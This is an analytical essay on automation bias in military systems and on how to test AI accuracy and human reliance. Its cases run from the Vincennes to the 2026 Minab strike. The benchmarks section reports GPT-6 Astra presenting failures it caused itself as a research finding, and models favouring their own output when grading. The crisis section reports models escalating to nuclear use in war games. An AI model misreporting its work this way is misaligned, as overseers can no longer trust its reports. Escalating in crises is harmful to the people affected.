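On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people aboard. The crew mistook the aircraft, which was climbing after take-off from Bandar Abbas, for an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards them. The ship used Aegis, which combines radar, displays and missile control. Kahn and colleagues write in the CSET brief on automation bias that Aegis worked correctly and identified the aircraft as civilian and climbing.

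The US Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, supports only part of that claim. The ship's data tapes showed that Aegis had tracked the aircraft accurately, and that the aircraft had climbed throughout and was transmitting a civilian code. But Aegis did not label it an airliner, and the ship classified it as "unknown, assumed enemy". The code couldn't prove that the aircraft was civilian, because military aircraft can transmit such codes too.

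One console also gave a misleading reading. A sailor reported a code that the crew associated with F-14s, but the tapes showed that the airliner had never sent it. The investigators thought he had probably left the console set to read signals from the area around Bandar Abbas airfield, where it could have picked up a genuine code from a military aircraft on the ground.

The displays did not make the climb obvious either, because the large screens in front of the captain did not show altitude. Smaller readouts gave it as a number, so an operator had to compare successive figures to tell whether the aircraft was going up or down. The investigators concluded that Aegis had functioned as designed, and that the captain might not have fired if he had relied on its data alone. They also recommended, however, that the Navy look into marking aircraft on the large screens as ascending or descending.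 The common claim is therefore right about the radar data but goes too far in saying that Aegis identified the airliner.

The crew's expectations strongly influenced what they believed. Kahn and colleagues note that the ship was already fighting Iranian vessels, that intelligence had suggested an assault that weekend, and that an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, USS Stark, a year earlier. After the report of an F-14, crew members called out a descent that the tapes do not show. The investigators called this "scenario fulfilment": people unconsciously fitted the evidence to the attack they expected.

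The crew had about seven minutes between the airliner's take-off and their missile launch. They radioed warnings and got no answer. One sailor looked for the flight in a civilian timetable but missed it. The crew could still have read the altitude again, or asked the nearby frigate USS Sides, whose captain had judged the aircraft to be no threat. In effect, they trusted a shipmate's report over better data from Aegis. This was under-reliance on the system, but hardly algorithm aversion, because nobody considered its altitude figures and decided to reject them.

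### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air-defence missile system shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March, a Patriot battery destroyed a British Tornado returning to base and killed both crew members. On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Kahn and colleagues count a third friendly-fire incident, in which a Patriot battery was mistaken for an enemy missile system.

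In the Tornado's case the output was wrong. According to the British Ministry of Defence's summary of its inquiry, published in 2004, Patriot's software classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The software used generic criteria that had not been adapted to the threat in Iraq. The battery also sent a radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but got no reply, probably because the Tornado's equipment had failed.

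The crew had about a minute to decide and few ways to check, with limited contact with other units because their communications equipment was still in transit. The inquiry thought the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its course changed, so waiting might have prevented the shootdown. But the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had given them little practice in recognising false alarms.

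The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in 2005. Kahn and colleagues report that it found Patriot's operating philosophy, procedures, displays and software unsuited to the mission. The board's figures also show a base-rate problem. Patriot engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles during the war, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Two shootdowns in 41,000 sorties is an error rate of only about 1 in 20,000, but of the nine missiles and two aircraft that Patriot engaged, about one in five was friendly. Crews who knew that nearly everything in the sky was friendly had good reason to question any hostile classification.

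Having a person in the loop did not prevent these incidents. Kahn and colleagues note that in some of them, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a human confirmed the wrong target.

### How the Army and Navy used similar machines

Users of Patriot and Aegis had almost the same choices. They could identify each aircraft themselves, let the system identify it, or let the system fire unless someone stopped it. Kahn and colleagues argue that the Army and Navy nevertheless taught them different habits. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default because a ballistic missile leaves very little time to decide, and critics said Patriot training favoured rote drills over judgment. The Navy involved several qualified sailors in identifying each aircraft and taught them that parts of Aegis could fail.

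The paper describes the Army's approach as a bias towards the system and the Navy's as a bias towards the human. Its main point is that both approaches ended in disaster. The Patriot crews followed a wrong classification, and the Vincennes crew failed to take in correct data.

The contrast is useful but rests on little evidence. Three Patriot incidents and one Aegis shootdown, in different wars, cannot show which approach is safer. The quoted Navy manual also dates from 1991, three years after the Vincennes disaster, so it may reflect lessons from that disaster rather than the habits that led to it. The manual told crews who got no friendly reply to send aircraft to look at the contact but, if time was short, to assume it was an enemy. That rule favours firing, even when crews have been taught to doubt the machine.

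### Israel and 7 October 2023

On 7 October 2023, Hamas fighters broke through the barrier around Gaza, killed about 1,200 people and took 251 hostages. Israel had equipped the barrier with cameras, sensors and remotely operated guns, so many commentators blame the failure on relying too much on technology. The published inquiries give some support to this view, but none to the further claim by some commentators that AI was to blame.

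In February 2025, the Israeli military released its main findings on the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. Its intelligence officers had long believed that Hamas did not want a full-scale war and could not mount a large ground attack. They had obtained a Hamas plan for such an attack and judged it unrealistic. The night before the attack, they saw several warning signs, including the activation of Israeli SIM cards in Gaza, and found harmless explanations for them. Soldiers who watched the border cameras have said that they reported suspicious activity for months and that their superiors dismissed it.

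On this evidence, much of the information was right and people with authority misread it. A better detector might only have given them one more signal to explain away. No published inquiry has found that an AI system missed the attack or indicated to officers that the border was safe.

The argument that commanders relied too heavily on sensors concerns the barrier and the number of troops behind it. Commanders believed that the barrier would stop or slow any attackers and that the sensors would give them time to bring up reinforcements. On the morning of the attack, Hamas used drones and gunfire to disable cameras, remotely operated guns and communications. The commanders' plan depended on this equipment working, although destroying it was an attacker's obvious first move. They could have tested the plan by switching the sensors off in an exercise, or kept enough troops nearby to cope without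 them.

It remains unclear how much trust in the sensors mattered compared with the mistaken view of Hamas. An officer who expects no invasion will post few troops even if he does not trust the sensors. The military inquiries did not examine the government's decisions, and in November 2025 a panel of senior officers under Sami Turgeman, a retired general, found several of the inquiries inadequate. At the end of 2025, Israel still had no independent state commission of inquiry. The attack may be a case of over-trust in sensors, but there is much stronger evidence that officers trusted a mistaken theory about the enemy.

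### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, a missile struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' elementary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (Frankel, 2026) describes it as the war's deadliest reported strike. Counts of the dead differ. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) gives 156 civilians, including 120 children, while Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) reported in March that at least 165 people had died. Truthout reported in September that a UN inquiry had called the strike a war crime and counted 123 children among the dead.

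Most reports trace the error to old data. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), carrying reporting by the Washington Post, explains that the school had once been part of an Iranian naval base. By 2015 a wall separated the two, and by early 2016 the school had its own entrances. The school may still have had links to the Revolutionary Guards' navy, but satellite images showed that the site had changed. According to Just Security, an online journal, a preliminary American inquiry blamed outdated target coding by the Defense Intelligence Agency.

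Such a record can enter the process long before anyone chooses what to strike. Defense One (2026) says that an intelligence directorate first builds a database of thousands of possible targets, along with lists of places not to strike, such as schools. Other staff then match targets with weapons, and a lawyer advises the commander on the consequences. If the database listed the school as part of a naval base, everyone could do the later steps properly and the strike could still hit the school.

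Accounts differ on what people could have known. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but others missed the note, and the military's systems did not share information. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays a more damaging account from CNN, in which three sources said that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for "expediency".

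Both accounts may be true, since an alert that a record is old is different from a note about a new wall. But they call for different remedies. If the note never reached the people planning the strike, the Pentagon needs to connect its databases. If officials saw the alerts and carried on, it needs a rule that stops them from approving a target until someone has rechecked it.

CNN's account also complicates the idea that people simply trusted software too much. According to CNN, the software correctly flagged the old record for checking, and people overruled it. They trusted the record too much and the warning too little, and may have seen both on the same screen.

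Someone could have made that check with ordinary satellite images. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that software can compare old and new images for changes, but that it is unclear whether anyone asked for such a comparison. Without one, the article adds, human reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target. If CNN's sources are right, though, the alerts had given the reviewers a reason to doubt it.

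### What part AI played at Minab

Maven, which US forces used to plan strikes in the war, uses machine learning, unlike the older systems. The Decoder reports that Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, was embedded in Maven and suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. But heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* concludes that a chatbot like Claude apparently played no decisive role in selecting this target. Semafor's sources blame humans. O'Connor, summarising press reports that cite American officials, lists over-reliance on AI alongside outdated intelligence and ignored warnings. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that critics make a similar charge about the bombing in general.

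These claims conflict less than they seem to, because over-reliance on AI is itself a human failure. It is unclear what Maven did with the school's record. It may only have displayed the record. It may also have ranked the site highly because the record called it military, or combined the record with other data in a way that made it look newly confirmed. To find out, investigators would need Maven's logs, including what it displayed, when, and how long anyone looked at it.

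Maven's published accuracy does not answer this, because it measures how well software recognises things in images. Air Force Times reports that in 2024 Maven correctly identified about 60 percent of objects, and fewer than 30 percent in bad conditions, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. The reported error at Minab was in a stored record, and even perfect image recognition would have corrected it only if someone had applied it to a recent picture of the site.

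Neither company accepts that its product caused the strike. Palantir, which makes Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (*Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, Outlook India, 2026). That could be true in the narrow sense that software which accurately displays an old record has not malfunctioned, but the design may still have made the record's age easy to overlook. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role Claude had played, if any (*Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*, The Next Web, 2026). His statement leaves open the possibility that Claude contributed, and it also means that the model's maker may be unable to learn from the case.

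In remarks broadcast by Democracy Now!, Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the region, likewise said that humans always make the final decision on what to shoot. Even if that was true at Minab, it doesn't show that anyone checked how old the information was. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses told Congress in September that human approval might not be enough to keep control. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that in his experience civilian casualties often came from "false assumptions that go unchallenged", and that AI that copies current practice can speed up such errors.

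By 26 November 2026, almost nine months after the strike on a school in Iran, the Pentagon had not released its findings. It had opened a formal investigation in March and interviewed service members. However, The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relayed a CNN report that the Pentagon had delayed a related review of the intelligence. Lawmakers demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported that the Pentagon planned to withhold the report until after the midterm elections on 3 November.

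For now, wrong data and a missing human check are the best-supported explanations. Nobody has shown publicly that an AI model produced a wrong output about the school, but it remains possible. Most of the evidence comes from anonymous officials, some of whom may want to protect a program or a colleague.

### Comparing the cases

A less well-known case from 2026 does involve a wrong AI output. *AI-Generated “Intel” Nearly Sparked US War With China* (Walker, 2026) retells a CNN report about an analyst at a US special operations command who used AI to work out what a Chinese ship near the Middle East was carrying. The AI wrongly indicated components for a nuclear weapon, and the analyst put this in a report. The military sent aircraft and prepared to board the ship before anyone discovered the mistake. In one source's judgment, it "almost started a war". The public account does not explain who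 found the error or how.

| Case | Machine learning? | Wrong output | Wrong data | Human check | Error of trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet false alarm, 1983 | No | Yes, five false launches | No sign of it | Made, and it worked | None by Petrov |
| USS Vincennes, 1988 | No | Not in the radar track | Probably a code from another aircraft | Attempted, but failed | Too little reliance on correct data |
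| Patriot and the Tornado, 2003 | No | Yes, aircraft classified as a missile | No reply to the radio query | Missing, with little time or means | Over-trust |
| Israel, 7 October 2023 | None shown to have played a part | None established | None established | Failed, as officers dismissed warnings | Possibly over-trust in the barrier |
| Minab, 2026 | Yes, part unclear | None established | Yes, an outdated record | Reportedly missing | Over-trust in the record; in AI, unproven |
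| Chinese ship, 2026 | Yes | Yes, false cargo | Unknown | Late | Over-trust |

These cases are not a fair sample, so counting rows won't show which kind of error is most common. Four of the six became known because people died. Errors that someone catches in time often leave no wreckage and lead to no public inquiry, which makes human checks look less effective than they are. Secrecy hides other accidents, especially in nuclear warning and intelligence. Petrov's decision became public only in the 1990s, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, and the false report about the Chinese ship came out through the press months later.

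## Testing what the system can do

To measure a system's error rate, an institution has to run it on cases with known answers and record every hit, miss and false alarm. Accidents cannot provide that rate, because nobody counts the cases that went well. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), from GAO, which audits federal programmes for the US Congress, separates developmental testing, which gives designers feedback before production, from operational testing in realistic conditions. It also found that weapons programmes regularly start from optimistic assumptions about test results.

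In a sound test, the testers first define the task precisely, the conditions in which the system will do it, and a human or existing process to compare it with. They then gather cases that the developer has not seen, and add poor conditions and attempts to deceive the system. Finally, they test the system together with the people who will use it.

### The task and the comparison

"Find tanks" is too vague to test. In *Sensing the Threat*, Pierson (2026) explains that an analyst often needs to know only that an object is a tank and not a truck, but targeting may require telling a T-72 from a T-90. Pierson is a former director for analysis at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which studies satellite imagery for the US government. Testers can score a more specific task, such as "Mark every T-72 and T-90 in daytime satellite images of open farmland, and say which is which." They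 should also write down beforehand how many misses and false alarms they will accept, or they may be tempted to accept whatever the system achieves.

How much error is acceptable depends on where the system will be used. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about Project Maven, describes how planners think about a war in the Pacific. In a stretch of sea where they expect only enemies, they would use software that can detect a ship but not identify it. That is reasonable only if the neutral ships have left, so a test for this use should include some that have not.

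Comparing the system with people is just as important. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book, reports that a member of the Maven team told her "the machine can't be worse than a human". Testers can check this by giving people and software the same images, with the people working as they would on an ordinary shift. Pierson observes that intelligence agencies often hold AI to a higher standard than human analysts, and a shared test also makes that visible.

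Sometimes there is no human analyst to compare the software with. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a satellite company's 2022 estimate that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its images. Without software, nobody would look at most of those images, so software that finds 60 of 100 missile launchers is a large improvement, as long as its false alarms don't overwhelm the analysts. But if a commander will base a strike on an image, a trained analyst would otherwise review it, and the same software may do worse than that analyst.

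### Cases the maker has not seen

A model can score well on its training images because it has memorised them. Testing it on a random tenth held back from training does not solve this for drone video, because neighbouring frames are almost identical. Testers should instead hold back all the images from certain places and dates, and the safest test images are those taken after the developer finished the model. Pierson complains that secrecy rules keep developers from data they need for retraining. Those rules slow improvement, but they also leave the government with images it can use for testing because the model has not been trained on them.

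The test set needs plenty of harmless scenes, such as farm tractors and empty fields, or it can't measure false alarms. It also needs reliable labels. If the testers mislabel 5 percent of the scenes, a perfect system will score about 95 percent. A test set becomes less useful once the maker learns which cases the system failed and corrects those failures, so the next test needs new cases.

### How many trials a claim needs

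Suppose a system gets through n independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians usually rule out any value of p that would make the run less than 5 percent likely, so the highest rate still in play satisfies

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

If a system completes n trials without a failure, the 95 percent upper bound on its failure rate is the p that solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for small p the bound is about 3/n. Thus 300 trials without a failure support the claim that the failure rate is below 1 percent, and 3,000 support the claim that it is below 0.1 percent. A single failure in 300 trials raises the bound to about 1.6 percent.

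The rule protects the buyer from a bad system but can also reject a good one. A system that fails once in 200 trials has half the failure rate that a 1 percent limit allows, yet it has only a 22 percent chance of completing 300 trials without a failure. A larger test that allows a few failures is less likely to reject such a system.

Testers need far more cases to compare two options when their accuracy is similar. If analysts identify 84 percent of objects and software identifies 60 percent, about 50 cases for each will usually be enough to detect the difference. If the rates are 95 and 93 percent, testers need about 2,200 cases for each.

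All of this assumes that the trials are independent and come from the conditions in question. Three hundred images of the same parade ground on the same morning amount to little more than one trial. Trials without an error over desert are no evidence about cities, so a buyer who wants the 1 percent claim to hold in each of five settings needs 300 trials in each, or 1,500 in total.

### Attacks that nobody can sample

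No feasible trial can supply these numbers for nuclear warning. To support a claim that its miss rate is below 1 percent, the system would have to detect 300 attacks in a row. In the worked example on missile warning, an attack occurs once in 100,000 days, so 300 attacks would take about 82,000 years.

False alarms are easier to test, because every quiet day is a trial. A new system could run silently beside the old one, and 3,000 days without a false alarm, just over eight years, would support a rate below 0.1 percent a day. Replaying old sensor data would be quicker. Forty years of records contain about 14,600 days. If the system raised no false alarms on them, that would support a rate below about 0.02 percent a day, provided that the sensors have not changed and the developers did not train the model on the same records.

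Simulated attacks can partly make up for the lack of real ones. Engineers can generate thousands of launches in different seasons and weather, flood the system with messages, or imitate a broken component, like the chip that caused false alarms at NORAD in 1980. They can also check the simulator against real missile tests and satellite launches. Failures in simulation reveal weaknesses that engineers can fix.

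Success in simulation is weaker evidence. Detecting all 3,000 of 3,000 simulated attacks supports a miss rate below 0.1 percent only for attacks like the ones the simulator produces. If the same simulator produced the training data, the result may show only that the model has learned to recognise that simulator's output. Horowitz warns that dependence on simulated data makes a flaw in the algorithm more likely. A simulation also leaves out whatever its designers did not think of. The Soviet false alarm of 1983 is usually attributed to sunlight reflected off high clouds, which a simulated test would have included only if somebody had already suspected the problem.

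### Bad weather, damage and deception

Real conditions are often worse than those in the training data. *Point, click, destroy*, another review of Manson's book, reports that Maven's algorithms struggled in Ukraine with snow and with Russian tanks whose turrets had blown off. Manson says in the interview with Bateman that American teams gathered new images and had companies retrain the algorithms overnight. The teams were supporting Ukraine from outside and had time to do this, but a unit under attack might not.

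Testers can measure the effect of bad conditions by showing the system the same scene in clear conditions and then with cloud, darkness, snow or a failed sensor. They should also record whether its confidence drops along with its accuracy. A system that reports lower confidence in snow is much less dangerous than one that still reports 95 percent confidence when it is wrong.

Resistance to deception needs a separate test, in which a team tries to fool the system. For image recognition, the team might use decoys, nets and paint. For a chatbot that summarises intelligence, they might slip a forged report among the real ones. Horowitz raises the possibility that an adversary, or even a third party, could feed false signals to an AI used to detect missile launches.

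The 3/n rule does not apply here, because an enemy does not pick cases at random. If the team finds a net that hides a launcher nine times in ten, a system with a 1 percent miss rate on ordinary images may miss 90 percent of the launchers in a war. A more useful result is how long the team needed to find the trick, what equipment it used, and whether the trick still worked after the system's maker tried to fix it.

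### Testing people and system together

A system's score on its own does not predict how well a unit will do with it. Kraus recounts that special operators in Somalia found Maven's first software useless and disconnected it. A contractor later helped them get some value from it, and during one raid an algorithm detected a person hiding in bushes whom the human screeners had all missed. At the other extreme, an officer told Manson how he or she would rapidly agree with the algorithm: "Accept. Accept. Accept."

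Suppose analysts miss 16 of every 100 launchers and the software misses 40. If their misses are unrelated and the analysts still search every image, the two together will miss about 6. If the analysts look only at what the software has marked, they will miss at least 40, far more than they missed without it. Only a test can show where a real unit falls between these figures. The test should use equally hard cases to compare analysts alone, the software alone, and analysts with the software.

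CSET's *Building the Tech Coalition* describes how soldiers in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps and technology companies used the Scarlet Dragon exercises to develop the Maven Smart System. Repeated exercises let users find problems while the software was still easy to change. GAO also recommends that testers collect users' views throughout development. But soldiers who help to build a system learn its quirks, so the final test needs ordinary users who had no part in building it.

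### Checking confidence scores

The test should also check whether the system's confidence scores are right. About 95 percent of the detections it marks as 95 percent certain should be correct. Pierson notes that there is little official doctrine on how to handle such scores in operations.

A common summary is the expected calibration error. Testers sort the detections into groups with similar scores, find the gap between stated confidence and the share correct in each group, and average the gaps according to the size of the groups:

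ECE = sum over groups of (group size / total) × |stated confidence − share correct|

Take 1,000 detections. The software gives 600 of them a confidence of 95 percent, and 85 percent of these are right. It gives the other 400 a confidence of 70 percent, and 72 percent of these are right. The error is

(600/1,000) × |95 − 85| + (400/1,000) × |70 − 72| = 6.0 + 0.8 = 6.8 points

Nearly all of the mismatch between confidence and accuracy comes from overconfidence in the highest-scoring detections. If the scores were accurate, 30 of the 600 most confident detections would be wrong, but 90 are. A commander who requires 95 percent certainty before striking a building would be acting on detections that are right 85 percent of the time. Chance can't plausibly explain this gap, since with 600 cases the true accuracy probably lies between 82 and 88 percent. The 2-point gap in the lower group could easily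 be due to chance.

A low calibration error does not make the scores useful. In this example, about 80 percent of the detections are right. If the software gave every detection a confidence of 80 percent, the error would be almost zero, but the scores would no longer help anyone tell a strong detection from a weak one.

As with overall accuracy, an average can hide differences between desert and city results, so testers need to repeat the check for each condition. They also have to count misses separately, because the software gives no score to a launcher it doesn't mark.

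Overconfidence is often fairly easy to correct. If detections shown with 95 percent confidence are right 85 percent of the time, the screen can show 85 percent instead. The testers should work out the correction on one set of cases and check it on another. The correction will hold only while conditions stay similar to those in the tests.

### Published results for image recognition

Few accuracy figures for military image recognition are public, and most of them concern Maven. One of the earliest comes from Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*. The others come from Manson's book and her 2024 Bloomberg article, *AI Warfare Is Already Here*.

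| Period | Setting | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| December 2017 | First week of combat trials, Middle East | About 80% accuracy (Trajectory Magazine) |
| Early use | Drone video, Somalia | More than half of detections wrong (Kraus) |
| No date given | Afghanistan | 70% success (*Point, click, destroy*) |
| No date given | Philippines, same models | 30% success (*Point, click, destroy*) |
| 2024 | Objects in general | About 60%, against 84% for human analysts (Manson, Bloomberg) |
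| 2024 | Snow and similar conditions | Under 30% (Manson, Bloomberg) |

The first two results could both be true of the same software, although they look contradictory. Suppose it examines 1,000 patches of ground, of which 100 contain a vehicle, and marks 75 of those and 175 empty ones. It has classified 800 patches correctly, an accuracy of 80 percent, but 175 of its 250 detections, or 70 percent, are wrong. "Accuracy" and "success" can each mean several things, and it is seldom clear from the public accounts which meaning is intended. A buyer should insist on seeing the hit rate and the false-alarm rate.

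The drop from 70 to 30 percent is the most instructive of these results. According to the review, people in Afghanistan stood out against dusty yellow ground, while in the Philippines they walked in front of thick green jungle. An officer who had learned to trust the models in Afghanistan would have trusted them far too much in the Philippines.

Recognition on board drones has been harder still. Manson says in the interview that engineers adapted Maven's algorithms to run on drones and trained them on images of Chinese ships. The software sometimes recognised a Chinese destroyer, but the effort fell short, partly because deliveries were late and the software was difficult to fit to many kinds of drone.

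Later public results mostly measure speed and staffing. The best known concerns the 18th Airborne Corps's 20-person targeting team, and CSIS dates it to exercises in 2023 and 2024. CSIS adds that Maven has by all accounts improved dramatically since then, which is plausible, but no public accuracy figure seems to have replaced those from 2024. Anyone who still expects 60 percent accuracy may trust the system too little, but it would be a guess to assume that it has overtaken human analysts.

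Pierson considers image recognition a mature technology for spotting changes and tracking objects, and blames institutions for adopting it too slowly. She may well be right about common vehicles in familiar terrain, but she also says that, for targeting, agencies must validate a model's outputs across sensors, conditions and time. NGA has begun to formalise such checks. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reports that the agency has set evaluation criteria and a standard "model card", a summary of what a model is for and how it performs. It has accredited two models, one of them within Maven.

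### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have tested language models on military and diplomatic decisions mainly through war games. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi, Reuel and colleagues tested five models, having each one play all eight invented countries over two simulated weeks. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases a model used nuclear weapons. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Payne set three newer models against each other in 21 simulated nuclear crises. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95 percent of the games.

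Neither result shows that the models did worse than people would have, since people also take risks in games that they would avoid in real life. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso, Ganz and colleagues, 2024) compared people with models by giving a fictional crisis between the United States and China to 214 national security experts and to language models. The experts and the models broadly agreed, but they differed on particular actions, and the models could be more aggressive.

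Models also differ in the advice they give. Jensen, Reynolds, Atalan and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on 400 expert-written scenarios in their *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions Benchmark*. Some models recommended escalation much more readily than others, and the same model's advice often changed with the country it was advising. A ministry that replaces one model with another may therefore unintentionally change the advice its staff receive.

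These studies measure tendencies, because a crisis in a game has no correct answer. They also used models older than those now in service. Intelligence work is easier to score because an agency could use several hundred questions whose answers are now known, such as what a ship was carrying, and give the model only the reports that analysts had at the time. For some of the questions, the reports should not contain the answer. A model that names a cargo anyway has made the kind of error that nearly led to the boarding of a Chinese ship in 2026.

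### Benchmarks and real work

Suppliers of language models usually quote benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks with automatic scoring. The research group Epoch AI combines many of them into one index. In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 were roughly tied at the top. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) then tested both models on tasks from Epoch's own work, with people grading the results by the standard for employees. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent. No model met the full standard on any task.

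*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), which covers an earlier round, gives three reasons for such gaps. Benchmarks often compare new models with old ones instead of with people, they favour tasks that are easy to grade, and companies sometimes train their models to do well on these benchmarks. The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as data analysis, than on tasks that needed judgment. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22 percent of its runs could not return an answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models it was studying.

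A defence analyst could make the same mistake with a jammed sensor, and an automatic score might never reveal it. Hong and colleagues also stress that meeting 65 percent of the requirements does not mean doing 65 percent of the job. Epoch would have rejected or revised the work on every one of those tasks if an employee had handed it in, so a person still has to find and fix the errors. They did drop one task, making basic charts, because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try.

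The exact size of the 17-point gap is uncertain. The October round had only 11 tasks, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, so a few unusual ones could have moved the average. None of the tasks was military. Still, two models can tie on an index and differ on a particular job. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, found a similar pattern within the index itself, where GPT-6 Astra was two points ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 overall but three points behind it in software engineering.

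A headquarters choosing a model to draft plans should test each candidate on a few dozen tasks from the headquarters' own past work and have experienced staff grade the results without knowing who or what produced them. Grading with another AI would be cheaper but less reliable. Hong found that models preferred their own output to better human work.

### Predicting where a system will fail

Even a good test covers only the cases in it. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, is funding a programme that might go further. The programme, AI Quantified, is exploring whether mathematics and better measurement can guarantee what an AI system will be able to do, and when and why it will fail (DARPA, 2024). In December 2025, Kitware's *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* (2025) announced a $3.7 million contract to build and run the programme's evaluations.

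The programme does not appear to have published results yet, so no institution can rely on such guarantees when deciding whether to field a system. These guarantees may be hard to obtain for large language models, whose inputs vary almost without limit.

DARPA identifies a weakness that testers can already test for. Most evaluations quiz AI like a student, but a model that answers a question correctly may fail when someone rewords the question. Testers can put each question in five or six ways, as different officers might, and count how often the answer changes. If it changes often, the model's score on a single wording overstates how far its users can trust it.

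## Measuring how far people rely on the system

Testing a system shows how often its advice is right, but the outcome also depends on which pieces of advice people follow. Two units that accept advice equally often can get very different results. A unit's trust is therefore not necessarily calibrated just because it accepts advice as often as the advice is right.

### Four outcomes

Advice can be right or wrong, and people can follow it or reject it. Suppose a system answers 200 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a vehicle is a rocket launcher, and gets 160 of them right. A unit then treats its answers like this:

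| | Advice right (160 cases) | Advice wrong (40 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Unit follows it | 128 right decisions | 32 wrong decisions (over-reliance) |
| Unit rejects it | 32 wrong decisions (under-reliance) | 8 right decisions |

The unit accepts 160 of the 200 answers, or 80 percent, which equals the system's accuracy. Yet the unit makes the right decision in only 136 cases, or 68 percent. If it had accepted every answer, it would have been right in 80 percent. The unit follows 80 percent of the right advice and 80 percent of the wrong advice, so it would do just as well by choosing at random which 40 answers to reject.

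Another unit might also accept 160 answers, of which 150 are right and only 10 are wrong. It would make the right decision in 180 cases, or 90 percent. With an acceptance rate of 80 percent, a unit could make the right decision in anywhere from 60 to 100 percent of cases.

An institution therefore needs two rates, the share of right advice that people follow (r) and the share of wrong advice that they follow (w). If the system's accuracy is a, then

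final accuracy = a × r + (1 − a) × (1 − w)

People improve on accepting everything only when they correct more errors than they introduce, that is, when

(1 − a) × (1 − w) > a × (1 − r)

The more accurate the system, the harder it is for users to improve results by overriding it. If the system is right 80 percent of the time, users must reject wrong advice at more than four times the rate at which they reject right advice for their overrides to do more good than harm. If it is right 95 percent of the time, the ratio must be more than nineteen to one.

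These formulas count every error equally. Suppose instead that all 200 answers recommend a strike, and that a wrong strike is ten times as bad as a missed target. The first unit's decisions then cause 352 points of harm, which is less than accepting everything would cause (400) but much more than rejecting everything would (160). However the two errors are weighted, people who can't tell good advice from bad never do better than whichever of those two policies causes less harm.

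Accepting an AI system's advice does not show that the advice influenced someone, because they might have given the same answer alone. Experimenters therefore often ask people for an answer first, then show them the advice and see whether they change their answer.

### Changing an answer about an aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, measured reliance on AI among 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Each person practised on five pictures of aircraft, with feedback, and then classified ten more as friendly or enemy, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most rounds they then saw advice from a supposed AI or human analyst and could change their answer. The survey described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in training. The advice was randomly right or wrong.

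People changed their answer in 23 percent of the cases where they received advice. When the adviser was an AI, the rate depended on how much they knew about AI and had used it. Horowitz and Kahn estimate it at 20 percent for people with the least background, 25 percent for those in the middle and 16 percent for those with the most. They interpret this pattern as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

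These rates count every change of answer, whether it corrected a mistake or introduced one, so a higher rate could mean more automation bias or better use of good advice. The share of changes that were improvements helps separate the two. Among people who had done badly in practice, that share rose from about 50 percent to nearly 70 percent as their background in AI increased. This supports the idea that experience helps people choose which advice to follow, but the estimate for the most experienced is uncertain because three quarters of respondents scored below about 0.31 on the 0-to-1 scale of AI background.

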